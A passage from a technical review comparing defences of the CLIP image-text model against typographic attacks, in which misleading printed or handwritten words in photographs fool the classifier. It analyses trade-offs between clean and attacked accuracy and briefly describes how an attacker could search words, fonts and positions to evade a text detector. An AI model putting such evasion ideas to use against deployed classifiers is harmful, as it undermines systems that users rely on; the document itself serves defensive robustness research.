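| λ = 3.0, prefix at the end of the sentence | 61.09% | 37.82% | 55.69% |

Without the identity loss, clean accuracy falls to 55.43%, so this term prevents most of the drop. Azuma and Matsui give no attacked accuracy for that version, so it is unclear whether the identity loss reduces robustness.

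Clean accuracy goes up and down by as much as 0.84 points as λ increases, although it should rise, because a higher λ puts more weight on preserving CLIP's answers. The variation is probably due to chance differences between training runs, and it is larger than the published 0.64-point drop in clean accuracy. With λ = 2.5 there is no drop, and with λ = 4.0 the prefix does better than the published version in all three columns. It would be wrong to pick the best row after seeing the test results, but the table suggests that 0.64 is a rather imprecise estimate.

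The identity loss alone raised accuracy on the handwritten notes by 4.3 points, although that training used no attacked images. Some of the improvement in the other rows may therefore have little to do with learning to resist text. Perhaps the extra word improves the class descriptions for these photographs, or perhaps the increase is mostly chance.

The prefix also works in other systems that use CLIP's text encoder, such as the object detector RegionCLIP. It raised the detector's score on attacked COCO images from 25.0 to 41.0 when the correct bounding boxes were supplied, and left the clean score practically unchanged. The gain was much smaller, from 11.0 to 14.4, when RegionCLIP had to find the objects itself, and the clean score again did not fall.

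### The three defences on the same model

In 2023, Azuma and Matsui compared their published version with the other two defences on ViT-B/32. The table gives the average accuracies and, in the last column, the break-even attack rate on the ten datasets (own calculation):

| | Clean | Printed words | Handwritten notes | Break-even rate, printed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% | |
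| Projection | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% | 81% |
| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% | 11% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% | 6% |

The projection loses 12.05 points on ordinary images and gains 2.85 on printed attacks, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about four in five images carried misleading text. PAINT loses 1.92 points and gains 15.34, while Defense-Prefix loses 0.64 and gains 9.61.

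Defense-Prefix has a lower break-even rate than PAINT. It is 1.28 points more accurate than PAINT on clean images but 5.73 points less accurate on printed attacks, so PAINT has the higher overall accuracy once more than about 18% of images carry printed distractors. Below 6%, the undefended model is more accurate overall than either.

With handwritten notes, the order of the defences changes. PAINT drops from first to last, and the projection moves up from last to a close second. The three sets of photographs differ a lot:

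| | Set by Materzyńska and colleagues (171 images) | PAINT set (110 images) | RTA-100 (1,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.27% | 50.00% | 47.20% |
| Projection | 77.78% | 55.45% | 57.60% |
| PAINT | 53.22% | 58.18% | 53.60% |
| Defense-Prefix | 71.93% | 63.64% | 58.00% |

The projection gains 34.5 points on the photographs that its own designers collected, compared with 10.4 on RTA-100 and 5.5 on the PAINT set. The average in the first table weights each set equally, although RTA-100 has almost six times as many images as the next largest. If every photograph counts equally, Defense-Prefix classifies 773 of the 1,281 correctly, three more than the projection, while PAINT classifies 691 and undefended CLIP 601.

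PAINT's training may explain why its results differ between print and handwriting. Changing all the weights of an image encoder gives it ample capacity to learn the look of the printed training words, which match the printed test sets in style. Defense-Prefix learns a single word vector, which has much less capacity. But it was trained on the same kind of images, and the projection on printed strings, so the style of the training images cannot be the whole explanation.

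Their version of PAINT was also trained on fewer images, about 38,000 counting repeats, compared with 256,000 in the work of Ilharco and colleagues. They tested only one point on its trade-off curve, with a mixing coefficient of α = 0.35, and used ViT-B/32, one of the smaller models, on which PAINT works least well. A smaller α would probably have reduced clean accuracy less, and more training might have improved the results under attack.

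### Differences between the ten datasets

The table lists the loss in clean accuracy and the gain in robustness to printed words for each of the ten datasets, in percentage points calculated from the accuracies that Azuma and Matsui report.

| Dataset | Projection: cost | Gain | PAINT: cost | Gain | Defense-Prefix: cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 7.64 | 5.81 | 0.20 | 16.80 | −0.46 | 10.73 |
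| Caltech101 | 8.11 | 10.76 | 0.16 | 19.60 | −0.64 | 15.57 |
| Pets | 12.34 | 4.66 | 2.12 | 17.58 | 0.13 | 13.93 |
| Cars | 18.39 | −5.23 | 3.42 | 12.42 | 1.25 | 7.62 |
| Flowers | 14.46 | 3.63 | 1.59 | 23.60 | 2.50 | 12.80 |
| Food | 29.13 | −12.86 | 3.63 | 16.67 | 0.49 | 11.52 |
| Aircraft | 5.76 | −2.55 | 1.26 | 3.63 | −0.27 | 3.66 |
| Textures | 8.29 | 7.50 | 1.96 | 11.07 | 3.93 | 6.07 |
| Scenes | 10.68 | 5.50 | 0.05 | 19.60 | 0.33 | 9.48 |
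| Satellite images | 5.66 | 11.36 | 4.78 | 12.45 | −0.87 | 4.79 |

Defense-Prefix was trained on 100 ImageNet classes and slightly improved clean accuracy on ImageNet. But accuracy fell from 44.57% to 40.64% on textures and from 66.32% to 63.82% on flowers. These two datasets account for nearly all of the average loss, because the gains and losses on the other eight almost cancel. The break-even rate is about 39% for textures and 16% for flowers, compared with 6% overall.

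A likely reason is that the identity loss compares probabilities only for the training classes, which are objects and animals. The names in the texture dataset are mostly adjectives such as "striped", and nothing in the training controls how the prefix affects them. The identity loss still partly protects accuracy on textures, which falls to 30.8% without it.

On textures, flowers and scenes, PAINT loses less clean accuracy than Defense-Prefix and gains more accuracy under attack, so it is the better choice at any attack rate. On satellite images, PAINT loses far more clean accuracy, although it also gains more under attack. For a user with one particular kind of image, results on the most similar dataset are a better guide than the averages.

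The projection's results vary the most. On cars, food and aircraft, it lowers accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images, so it is harmful at any attack rate. The loss on food is 29 points, nearly four times the loss on ImageNet, where its designers trained and tested it. Half of CLIP's dimensions may be enough to separate ImageNet's classes but not to tell one dish from another.

### Evidence on newer models

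Liu and colleagues report results for Defense-Prefix on five models newer than ViT-B/32, which dates from 2021. The models range from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. On average, Defense-Prefix lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 81.5% to 81.4% and raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1% to 63.6%, which gives a break-even rate of roughly 1%. On the images with signs and watermarks added by an image editor, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 70.1%.

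This is good evidence that the prefix still helps on larger models. It is weaker evidence about the loss of clean accuracy, because ImageNet-100 is the dataset Azuma and Matsui trained the prefix on, and the losses in earlier tests were on other datasets.

Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, borrow a training method from chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For an attacked image, the preferred answer is the object and the rejected one is the written word. With the text encoder frozen, the method measures how far training has moved the image vector from its old position v_old to a new one, v_new, in the desired direction:

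h = (v_new − v_old) · (t_object − t_word) / τ

Here t_object and t_word are the text vectors of the two labels, and τ is the temperature. In one version of the method, the loss is −log σ(βh). The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting chosen in advance. As h grows, the changes to the model shrink in proportion to σ(−βh), which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.12 when βh reaches 2. This keeps the image vectors from drifting ever further from the original ones.

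To protect clean accuracy, Afzali and colleagues add a second term that compares the new and old class probabilities on ordinary images, much like the identity loss of Defense-Prefix. They also show mathematically that the preference loss responds more strongly to the probability of the written word than to that of the object. Training could therefore reduce text confusion without raising accuracy by as much, because some of the probability could go to classes that match neither the word nor the object. They report that the trained models keep their accuracy on other tasks.

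All these methods have practical limits that accuracy does not measure. According to *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence for large vision-language models, Defense-Prefix depends on a classifier that works with class names, and PAINT requires access to the model's weights. An open question to a chatbot about a photograph does not include a list of class names to prefix, and users of a closed model cannot retrain its encoder. For a company with a large archive of CLIP image vectors, Defense-Prefix is the easiest to adopt because it changes only the text vectors. The projection would need one matrix multiplication per stored vector, and PAINT would require re-encoding every image.

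## Defences that switch off components or blur the text

The trained defences add something to CLIP or change its weights. Other defences remove the parts of the image encoder that carry information about written words into the image vector. If only a few parts do this, and they do little else, removing them should barely reduce clean accuracy. A simpler method blurs the text in the picture before CLIP processes it, leaving the model unchanged.

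### How Dyslexify chooses attention heads

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each one by a vector. It also has a *class token*, an extra vector that collects information from the patches layer by layer and ends up as CLIP's image vector. To collect this information, each attention head assigns a weight to every patch and to the class token itself. The weights add up to 1, and the head copies information into the class token in those proportions.

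Dyslexify, which Hufe and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, first ranks the heads by how much of their weight falls on text. To measure this, Hufe and colleagues printed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contained little other writing. For one head and one photograph, they calculated

share on text = weight on the bottom two rows of patches / weight on all patches

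The *typographic attention score* of a head is the sum of these shares over all the photographs. A head that spread its weight evenly over a grid of 14 × 14 patches would have an average share of 2/14, or about 14%. In ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean.

A high score does not prove that a head carries text. The words were always at the bottom, so a head that favours the bottom of any picture would score high too. The score also ignores what information the head copies from the patches. Dyslexify therefore tests the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score:

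1. Switch the head off by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, and keep off any heads chosen earlier.
2. Measure accuracy on the ImageNet-100 training images, with and without printed words.
3. If attacked accuracy has not risen, switch the head back on and try the next one. Ten such failures in a row end the search.
4. If attacked accuracy has risen but clean accuracy is now at least 1 point below the original model's, leave this head on and end the search. Otherwise, keep the head off and try the next one.

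An invented search might go like this:

| Head tried | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.0% | 50.0% | |
| A | 79.8% | 54.0% | keep off |
| B | 79.9% | 53.8% | switch back on |
| C | 79.4% | 58.0% | keep off |
| D | 78.9% | 60.0% | end the search |

Switching off head D would lower accuracy by another 0.5 points on clean images and raise it by 2 points on attacked ones, which is worthwhile if more than 20% of images carry misleading text. The one-point limit doesn't depend on the attack rate, so it is too strict for some users and too loose for others. The search also stops at the first head that breaks the limit, even if switching off a later head would have raised accuracy on attacked images without lowering it on clean ones.

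The real searches switched off 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 24 to 29 heads in each of the four larger models, which was at most about a tenth of any model's heads.

### Dyslexify's results

Accuracy under attack rose for every model on every test set. The table gives accuracy with Dyslexify in percent, with the gain in percentage points in brackets. The last three columns are for printed words.

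| Model | RTA-100 | Materzyńska set | PAINT set | ImageNet-100 | Food | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 68.3 (+12.0) | 85.0 (+31.1) | 72.7 (+14.6) | 66.8 (+19.9) | 78.3 (+22.6) | 16.2 (+5.9) |
| ViT-L | 71.0 (+16.6) | 60.6 (+10.0) | 76.4 (+14.6) | 72.2 (+20.3) | 82.2 (+26.6) | 23.3 (+9.5) |
| ViT-H | 68.3 (+15.2) | 72.2 (+26.7) | 70.9 (+21.8) | 75.3 (+21.3) | 83.0 (+28.7) | 29.4 (+8.1) |
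| ViT-g | 62.0 (+12.0) | 67.2 (+9.4) | 71.8 (+16.4) | 68.8 (+22.1) | 73.1 (+20.2) | 27.7 (+3.5) |
| ViT-bigG | 72.9 (+11.9) | 68.3 (+20.0) | 69.1 (+21.8) | 78.6 (+16.7) | 84.7 (+26.0) | 41.6 (+16.3) |

The search used ImageNet-100 images with printed words, so it favoured heads that help on such images. But the gains were mostly larger on food datasets, which the search did not use, and were also substantial on photographs of handwritten notes. The heads evidently carry information about text in general, not just the lettering used in the search.

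The clean results need the same caution. The one-point limit largely guarantees a small loss on ImageNet-100, so food and aircraft are more independent tests. The four models that lost accuracy on ImageNet-100 lost an average of 0.40 points there, 0.63 on food and 0.58 on aircraft (own calculation). ViT-L shows how much this can change the trade-off. The last two columns below are own calculations:

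| Test images for ViT-L | Clean cost (points) | Robustness gain (points) | Break-even attack rate | Share of damage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0.24 | 20.32 | 1.2% | 73% |
| Food | 1.17 | 26.55 | 4.2% | 76% |
| Aircraft | 1.74 | 9.51 | 15.5% | 42% |

On ImageNet-100, Dyslexify improves overall accuracy once just over one image in a hundred carries misleading text, but on aircraft images the threshold is about one in six. Perhaps some of the aircraft have useful writing on them, or the heads that Dyslexify switches off also detect fine visual details that distinguish one aircraft model from another. The published results do not show which explanation is correct.

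Hufe and colleagues also trained Defense-Prefix for the same ViT-L. Dyslexify was more accurate on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and the PAINT set (76.4% against 71.8%), but much less accurate on the Materzyńska set (60.6% against 82.8%). Across all 1,290 photographs in the three sets, Dyslexify classified 903 correctly, Defense-Prefix 850 and the undefended model 703 (own calculation). On clean images, Defense-Prefix lost less accuracy than Dyslexify on food but more on aircraft.

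### Skin lesions

For a medical test, Hufe and colleagues applied Dyslexify to WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L adapted to photographs of skin lesions. They chose the heads using a dataset called ISIC2019 and then tested the model on that dataset and three others:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attacked accuracy, before → after | Share of damage recovered (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
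| ISIC2019 | 77.80% → 77.47% | 55.19% → 70.92% | 70% |
| Melanoma | 84.10% → 84.40% | 62.10% → 81.40% | 88% |
| BCN20k | 31.99% → 32.49% | 19.65% → 26.46% | 55% |
| HAM10k | 35.66% → 40.20% | 19.48% → 24.42% | 31% |

Clean accuracy fell only on the dataset used for the search, the opposite of what one would expect if the search had overfitted to it. The 4.54-point rise on HAM10k is hard to interpret. Some of the photographs may contain distracting marks or writing that the model now ignores. But the undefended model classified only 36% of these images correctly, across seven classes, and a model this inaccurate may improve simply because an intervention makes it favour a more common class.

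Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many melanomas a model misses, which matters in a clinic because a missed melanoma is usually worse than a false alarm. A clinic would need separate error rates for benign and malignant lesions, with and without the defence.

### Finding text heads with random directions

Liu and colleagues argue that the weight on text patches is too noisy a guide, and also take into account what a head copies from each patch. In their method, every patch sends a head a short vector, and the head's output is the weighted sum of these vectors. To examine the output, they pick a random direction *u* and measure how far each patch's vector points along it. If Aⱼ is the weight on patch *j* and Vⱼ is the component of the patch's vector along *u*, the component of the output is

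F = Σⱼ Aⱼ × Vⱼ

They then ask how much F would rise if the head gave slightly more weight to patch *j*. The weights must still add up to 1, so extra weight on one patch takes weight from the others. The answer is

attribution of patch j = Aⱼ × (Vⱼ − F)

It is positive if the patch contributes more than the weighted average. Here is an invented case with three patches, ignoring the class token's own weight:

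| Patch | Weight A | Component V | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.136 |
| Object | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.184 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.048 |

F is 0.56 in this example. The *normalised text attribution score* is the average attribution over the text patches divided by the sum of that average and the average over all other patches, with negative attributions set to zero before averaging. The average is 0.136 for the text patch and (0 + 0.048) / 2 = 0.024 for the others, so the score is 0.136 / 0.160 = 0.85. A score of 0.5 would mean no preference for text. The weight alone would not distinguish the text patch from the object patch, since both have a weight of 0.4.

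The score of a head is the average over many images and many random directions, 16 for each dimension of the head's output. If a head has 64 dimensions, as is usual in ViT-B, that makes 1,024 directions. Liu and colleagues justify the random choice with a calculation. If a single direction reveals the text clearly with probability *p*, the number of directions needed to find at least one such direction with probability P is

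K ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.5% and P = 95%, this gives about 600 directions, but the calculation is only loosely connected to the method because the score averages over all the directions rather than picking the best one. The empirical evidence is more convincing. The scores varied less between random draws as the number of directions grew, and were already stable at eight directions per dimension.

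Finally, the method compares each head with the others in its layer:

z = (score of the head − mean score in the layer) / standard deviation in the layer

It selects every head whose z is above a threshold (1 by default) and makes those heads give all their weight to the class token, so they copy nothing from the image. The search needs 1,280 images with text added at known positions and takes less than a minute for the largest model. Dyslexify took almost seven hours for ViT-H when it used the full ImageNet-100 training set, although Hufe and colleagues note that a much smaller sample gives nearly the same heads.

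The two methods search different parts of the network. Liu and colleagues consider only the last fifth of the layers, whereas the head with the highest typographic attention score in ViT-B is near the middle. Yet ViT-B's results on RTA-100 are almost identical, at 68.7% for random directions and 68.3% for Dyslexify. Information about the text probably passes through several heads in succession, and interrupting it at different points has a similar effect.

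### The threshold as a trade-off curve

Liu and colleagues obtained the versions of ViT-H/14 with 4, 15 and 24 heads switched off by changing the threshold. The last column, an own calculation, gives the attack rate above which each setting beats the one in the row above:

| Threshold | Heads off | Clean accuracy | RTA-100 | Break-even with previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 83.8% | 53.4% | |
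| z = 2 | 4 | 83.9% | 66.5% | 0% |
| z = 1 | 15 | 83.3% | 76.3% | 6% |
| z = 0.5 | 24 | 83.2% | 75.9% | never |

Switching off the first four heads achieves more than half of the possible gain on attacked images without measurably reducing accuracy on clean ones. Switching off the next eleven adds 9.8 points on attacked images but loses 0.6 on clean ones. Liu and colleagues consider four heads too few, but a user who expects misleading text in 2% of images would do better to stop at four.

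The 6% break-even rate is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, ViT-H/14 has a clean accuracy of 82.9% with almost the same RTA-100 result as at z = 1, so the two clean accuracies seem to describe the same setting. With 82.9%, going from 4 to 15 heads would lower clean accuracy by 1.0 points, and the break-even rate would be about 9%. RTA-100 also lacks a matched clean set, so both rates combine accuracies from different kinds of photographs.

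### How much data Dyslexify gets

In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues gave Dyslexify the same sample that their own method uses, 0.1% of the ImageNet training set. They also list Hufe and colleagues' published results, which used the full ImageNet-100 training set. The table shows accuracy in percent and the change in clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 in percentage points, both averaged over five models. The printed average changes differ slightly from those calculated from the individual models' results, so the last column gives the recalculated averages.

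| Defence | RTA-100 | Materzyńska set | PAINT set | Clean change, printed | Clean change, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | | |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Dyslexify, small sample | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Dyslexify, full data | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | −0.54 | −0.50 |
| Random directions | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | −0.54 | −0.58 |

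Averaged over the three sets of photographs, random directions beat Dyslexify by 6.8 points when Dyslexify uses the small sample and by 4.6 when it uses the full data (own calculation), so about a third of the lead comes from limiting Dyslexify's data. The small sample is a fair test for someone with few labelled images, but the smaller lead is more relevant to someone who can use all of ImageNet-100.

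The lead also depends on the model. On RTA-100, random directions are 7.9 points ahead of full-data Dyslexify for ViT-H, but 2.1 points behind for ViT-L. More data does not always seem to help Dyslexify, since ViT-g did worse with the full data on all three sets. Differences between the tests may explain part of this. On the PAINT set, Liu and colleagues' percentages all correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 103, and Hufe and colleagues' to whole numbers out of 110, so the two groups apparently did not test on exactly the same photographs.

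Random directions give the highest accuracy under attack but also the largest average loss on clean images, though that loss is well below 1 point. Compared with Defense-Prefix, they lose 0.48 points more on clean images and gain 8.1 points more on RTA-100, so they are the better choice when more than about 6% of images are attacked (own calculation). However, all the clean figures come from ImageNet-100. Dyslexify lost more accuracy on food and aircraft images than on ImageNet-100, and random directions could too.

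### Switching off features of a sparse autoencoder

An attention head may do several things at once, so switching off a whole head can remove useful information along with the text. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried to remove smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of many simpler parts, called features:

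x = f₁ × n₁ + f₂ × n₂ + … + b + error

Each *n* is a fixed direction, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is active on the current image. *b* is a constant vector. Training keeps the error small and forces most activations to zero or close to it. With only a few features active at a time, each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as blond hair, a watery background or writing.

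Joseph and colleagues used ViT-B/32, whose internal vectors have 768 numbers, and trained autoencoders with 49,152 features. To find the features that respond to text, they compared ordinary ImageNet-100 images with copies carrying printed words, and selected every feature *j* for which

average fⱼ on images with printed words − average fⱼ on ordinary images > τ

They then added features whose directions had a cosine similarity above λ with a selected one, in case the first step had missed some. The final settings were τ = 1 and λ = 0.2. A similarity of 0.2 is well above chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.04 in magnitude. The procedure selected 495 features, about 1% of the total, and the defence sets their activations to zero.

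The results, in percent and rounded to whole points, are close to those of Defense-Prefix:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT set | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Autoencoder features off | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Joseph and colleagues claim the best result so far on the PAINT set, but the set has 110 photographs, so the one-point lead amounts to about one photograph. Defense-Prefix changes the text vectors and the autoencoder changes the image vectors, so the two can be combined, but the extra benefit is clear only on the Materzyńska set.

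The paper's only result on clean images is a loss of 0.7 points on ImageNet. With a gain of about 6 points on RTA-100, the break-even rate is roughly 10%, while the 25-point gain on the Materzyńska set would bring it below 3% (own calculation). The paper doesn't report clean accuracy for the combination or for the group's own version of Defense-Prefix. Azuma and Matsui measured a slight improvement on ImageNet with their prefix, but their undefended model scored 47.2% on RTA-100, compared with 66% here, so the two papers probably used different weights or test procedures.

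Removing features earlier in the network might also improve the trade-off. The defence removes them only after the last layer, but the same group had more success in layers 7 and 8 when classifying the gender of celebrities without relying on hair colour. Text might also be easier to separate in those layers. For the gender task, the group also switched off random features as a control. A similar control for text would show whether the 0.7-point loss comes from removing text features in particular.

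Liu and colleagues left this method out of the comparison in their follow-up paper, citing limited code availability, although Joseph and colleagues had announced the release of their code and autoencoders. They suggest that autoencoder steering levels off at about the performance of Defense-Prefix. Results from one small model, with changes at one layer, are weak evidence for such a general limit.

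### Suppressing heads only when they respond strongly

The follow-up by Liu and colleagues also uses a learned dictionary of features, but trains a separate encoder for each attention head. It uses the features only to choose which heads to suppress, based on one of two scores. The first is the text attribution score, calculated with learned features in place of random directions. The second is the *clarity score*, which measures how similar the CLIP vectors are for the images that activate a feature. A low clarity score suggests that the feature responds to text, because images that activate a text feature may have nothing in common except writing, while those that activate a "duck" feature all show ducks and so have similar vectors.

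Learning the features had no obvious benefit. On RTA-100, the text attribution score gave an average accuracy of 70.8% with learned features and 71.7% with random directions. On IN-100-Text, the images with signs and watermarks added by an editor, it gave 76.7% and 77.0%. Both papers report the same undefended averages on these two sets, so the comparison should be reasonably fair. Clean accuracy was also nearly the same, at 81.1% and 81.0%.

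A more useful addition is the test that limits suppression to heads with unusually strong output. A head that carries text should contribute more to the class token when the image contains text. Liu and colleagues measure the length of the vector that the head contributes, and suppress the head if

(length on this image − average length on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images > θ

They choose θ separately for each model from seven values between 0.25 and 3, taking the one with the highest accuracy on a set of attacked images. The average results over five models are:

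| Heads chosen by | Suppressed | Change in clean accuracy (points) | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity score | always | −1.0 | 69.9% |
| Clarity score | only if unusually active | −0.2 | 67.7% |
| Text attribution score | always | −0.4 | 70.8% |
| Text attribution score | only if unusually active | −0.3 | 69.4% |

The test helps most where constant suppression lowers clean accuracy most. In ViT-bigG/14, it cut the largest clean loss from 2.9 points to 0.4. With heads chosen by text attribution, the average clean loss was already small, and the test raised clean accuracy by only 0.1 points while lowering accuracy on RTA-100 by 1.4. With those differences, constant suppression is better overall if more than about 7% of images contain misleading text (own calculation from rounded figures).

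The clean test again uses familiar data, because ordinary ImageNet-100 images both define an "unusual" response and supply the test. Other kinds of images, such as satellite photographs, could make some heads more active even without any text, and the defence would then suppress those heads unnecessarily.

### Blurring the text

The most direct way to stop a word from influencing CLIP is to make it unreadable. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They ran each image through PaddleOCR, a program that finds text, and blurred the area inside every box it returned. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100-Typo:

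| Model | Undefended | Dyslexify | Blur | Both | Lead of blur over Dyslexify (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94 | 66.84 | 68.52 | 67.86 | 1.68 |
| ViT-L | 51.90 | 72.22 | 75.12 | 74.30 | 2.90 |
| ViT-H | 54.08 | 75.34 | 79.98 | 80.00 | 4.64 |
| ViT-g | 46.70 | 68.76 | 79.56 | 78.48 | 10.80 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.90 | 78.64 | 80.84 | 80.52 | 2.20 |

Blurring beat Dyslexify for every model. On average, it recovered 85% of the accuracy lost to the printed words, compared with 69% for Dyslexify (own calculation). Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 0.3 points in every case and fell by 0.07 points on average. The break-even rate is therefore about 0.3%, a third of Dyslexify's on the same images.

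For the three largest models, blurring is more accurate than Dyslexify on both clean and attacked images, so it is the better choice at any attack rate. For the smallest, ViT-B, Dyslexify raised clean accuracy to 75.00%, while blurring left it at 74.32%. Dyslexify is therefore more accurate overall for this model unless more than about 29% of images are attacked (own calculation).

Adding Dyslexify to the blur hardly helped ViT-H and slightly hurt the other models. If the detector had missed many words, Dyslexify should have corrected some of the resulting errors. It seems more likely that the detector found nearly all the words and that most of the remaining loss in accuracy occurs because the letters or the blur hide parts of the object.

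Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that blurring is a strong baseline and give two arguments for Dyslexify. First, blurring requires running a text detector on every image, whereas Dyslexify needs one search per model and no extra computation afterwards. This could matter to a company that processes billions of images, but the paper does not report how long the detector takes, so readers cannot weigh the time against the accuracy. Second, finding the heads that carry text helps explain how CLIP works, and blurring does not. That is a good reason to study the heads, but not a reason for someone who only needs a robust classifier to prefer Dyslexify.

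A stronger argument for Dyslexify would be that the test was easy for the detector, because the words were printed in Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial, which text detectors handle well. Hufe and colleagues give no blur results for RTA-100 or the other photographs of handwritten notes, where the writing is less regular and may be small or seen at an angle. The high accuracies on the *SCAM* photographs with the writing painted over suggest that removing handwriting works very well when all of it is found, but an automatic detector may miss some.

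An attacker who knows about the detector could also look for lettering that CLIP reads and the detector misses. Dyslexify has not been tested against comparable attacks. An attacker can try many words, fonts and positions and keep those that work, much as Goh and colleagues searched for effective words against the original CLIP. Hufe and colleagues consider attacks designed against Dyslexify infeasible because gradients cannot be used to optimise a written word, but this kind of search does not need gradients.

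Text can also be blurred in the training images before CLIP is trained, which avoids extra computation when the model is used. *Less is More* describes CLIP models trained on images with blurred text regions, or on data with the images containing text removed. In the test, each ImageNet photograph shows the name of the class that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 most often confuses with the correct one, which makes the test harder than one with random words. This approach requires training a new CLIP model from scratch, so it is of little use for protecting an existing one.

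Papers that leave out the blur baseline are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues compare their method with Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify, and Joseph and colleagues compare theirs with Defense-Prefix, but neither comparison includes blurring. Random directions beat full-data Dyslexify by an average of 4.6 points on photographs of notes, and blurring beats it by an average of 4.4 points on printed words (own calculation). Because the test sets differ, it is unclear whether random directions or blurring is better. Running the text detector on RTA-100 and IN-100-Text would show which is better without any new training. Until then, a claim to the best trade-off holds only among methods that alter CLIP or its prompts.

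## The loss of text reading that object accuracy does not show

A classifier that has lost the ability to read text may still score well on a test of object recognition alone. Blurring the text in ImageNet-100 images hardly changed CLIP's accuracy, so accuracy on those images is a poor measure of whether a model can read. Measuring the loss requires a test in which the correct answer is the text in the image.

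### Dyslexify on a word-recognition test

Hufe and colleagues tested how well CLIP reads text with Dyslexify, their defence that switches off text-carrying attention heads. They used IIIT5K, which contains pictures of single words, each with a lexicon of candidate words. CLIP picks a candidate as it picks a class in an object test. The medium lexicon is harder than the small one because it contains more wrong words.

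The table shows accuracy in percent without and with Dyslexify, and the changes in object accuracy in percentage points. The values without Dyslexify are calculated from the published drops.

| Model | Small lexicon | Medium lexicon | Objects, ordinary ImageNet-100 | Objects, with printed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.53 → 25.03 | 29.24 → 11.37 | +0.64 | +19.90 |
| ViT-L | 65.77 → 35.50 | 35.77 → 15.30 | −0.24 | +20.32 |
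| ViT-H | 63.50 → 51.27 | 34.97 → 26.40 | −0.34 | +21.26 |
| ViT-g | 65.10 → 51.40 | 37.30 → 27.27 | −0.66 | +22.06 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.84 → 54.47 | 45.07 → 29.40 | −0.34 | +16.74 |

With the defence, ViT-B became slightly better at recognising ordinary objects but lost more than half of its reading accuracy. If the test has 3,000 pictures, which fits the published percentages, the model recognised 1,666 words before the defence was applied and 751 afterwards. Someone who saw only the two object columns would conclude that the defence had not harmed this model.

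The reading losses vary much more between models than the robustness gains do. On the small lexicon, ViT-H lost 12 points and ViT-B lost 30, although ViT-H gained slightly more accuracy under attack. So a given gain in robustness does not seem to require a fixed loss in reading. One possible reason is that larger models have more heads that can carry text, and some of these still work after the defence. ViT-H could still recognise half of the words, so a good deal of information about text still reaches its image vector.

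### The case against testing only objects

Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, argue that the usual tests encourage this loss. If every question asks for an object, a model that ignores text gets the best score. Their example is a driving system, which must ignore a misleading word when it decides whether the car can proceed but read the sign when it needs the speed limit.

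Their benchmark, RIO-Bench, tests both abilities on the same photographs. It builds on TextVQA, a dataset of questions that people answer by reading text in a picture. The photographs come from Open Images, a collection that also has labels for the objects, so Waseda and colleagues could add an object question to each one. They then made copies with misleading text, which gives four combinations of task and condition:

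| Task | Original photograph | Attacked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | The model chooses the object from four options | The same question, with the name of a wrong object printed on the image |
| Read the text | For example, the model reads the numbers on some signs | The same question, with a wrong number printed on the image |

Because the scene is the same for both tasks, an easier photograph cannot explain why a model names the object but misreads the sign. Two unrelated datasets, one for objects and one for reading, would not rule out that explanation. There are 3,166 photographs for testing and 21,953 for training.

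In the object questions, the three wrong options differ in how closely they are related to the right one. If the answer is "traffic sign", the closest might be "fire hydrant", which is also a street item, and the most distant might be "boy". Any of the three can be the printed word, which gives a hard, a medium and an easy attack. For the reading questions, the language model Llama-3 wrote a wrong answer of the right kind, such as "300" where the signs show 617 and 619. A program printed this answer either near the text that the model being tested has to read or further away, without covering any original text.

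RIO-Bench scores the object questions by ordinary accuracy and the reading questions by comparing the model's answer with those of ten people. An answer gets full marks if at least four of them gave it, 90% if three did, 60% if two did and 30% if one did.

There is also an open-ended version of the object question, without options. Here CLIP's text encoder compares the model's answer with the names of all the Open Images classes and finds the five closest. With T = 1 if a correct class is among them, W = 1 if the printed word is, and 0 otherwise, the score is

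R-CLIP-M = T − W

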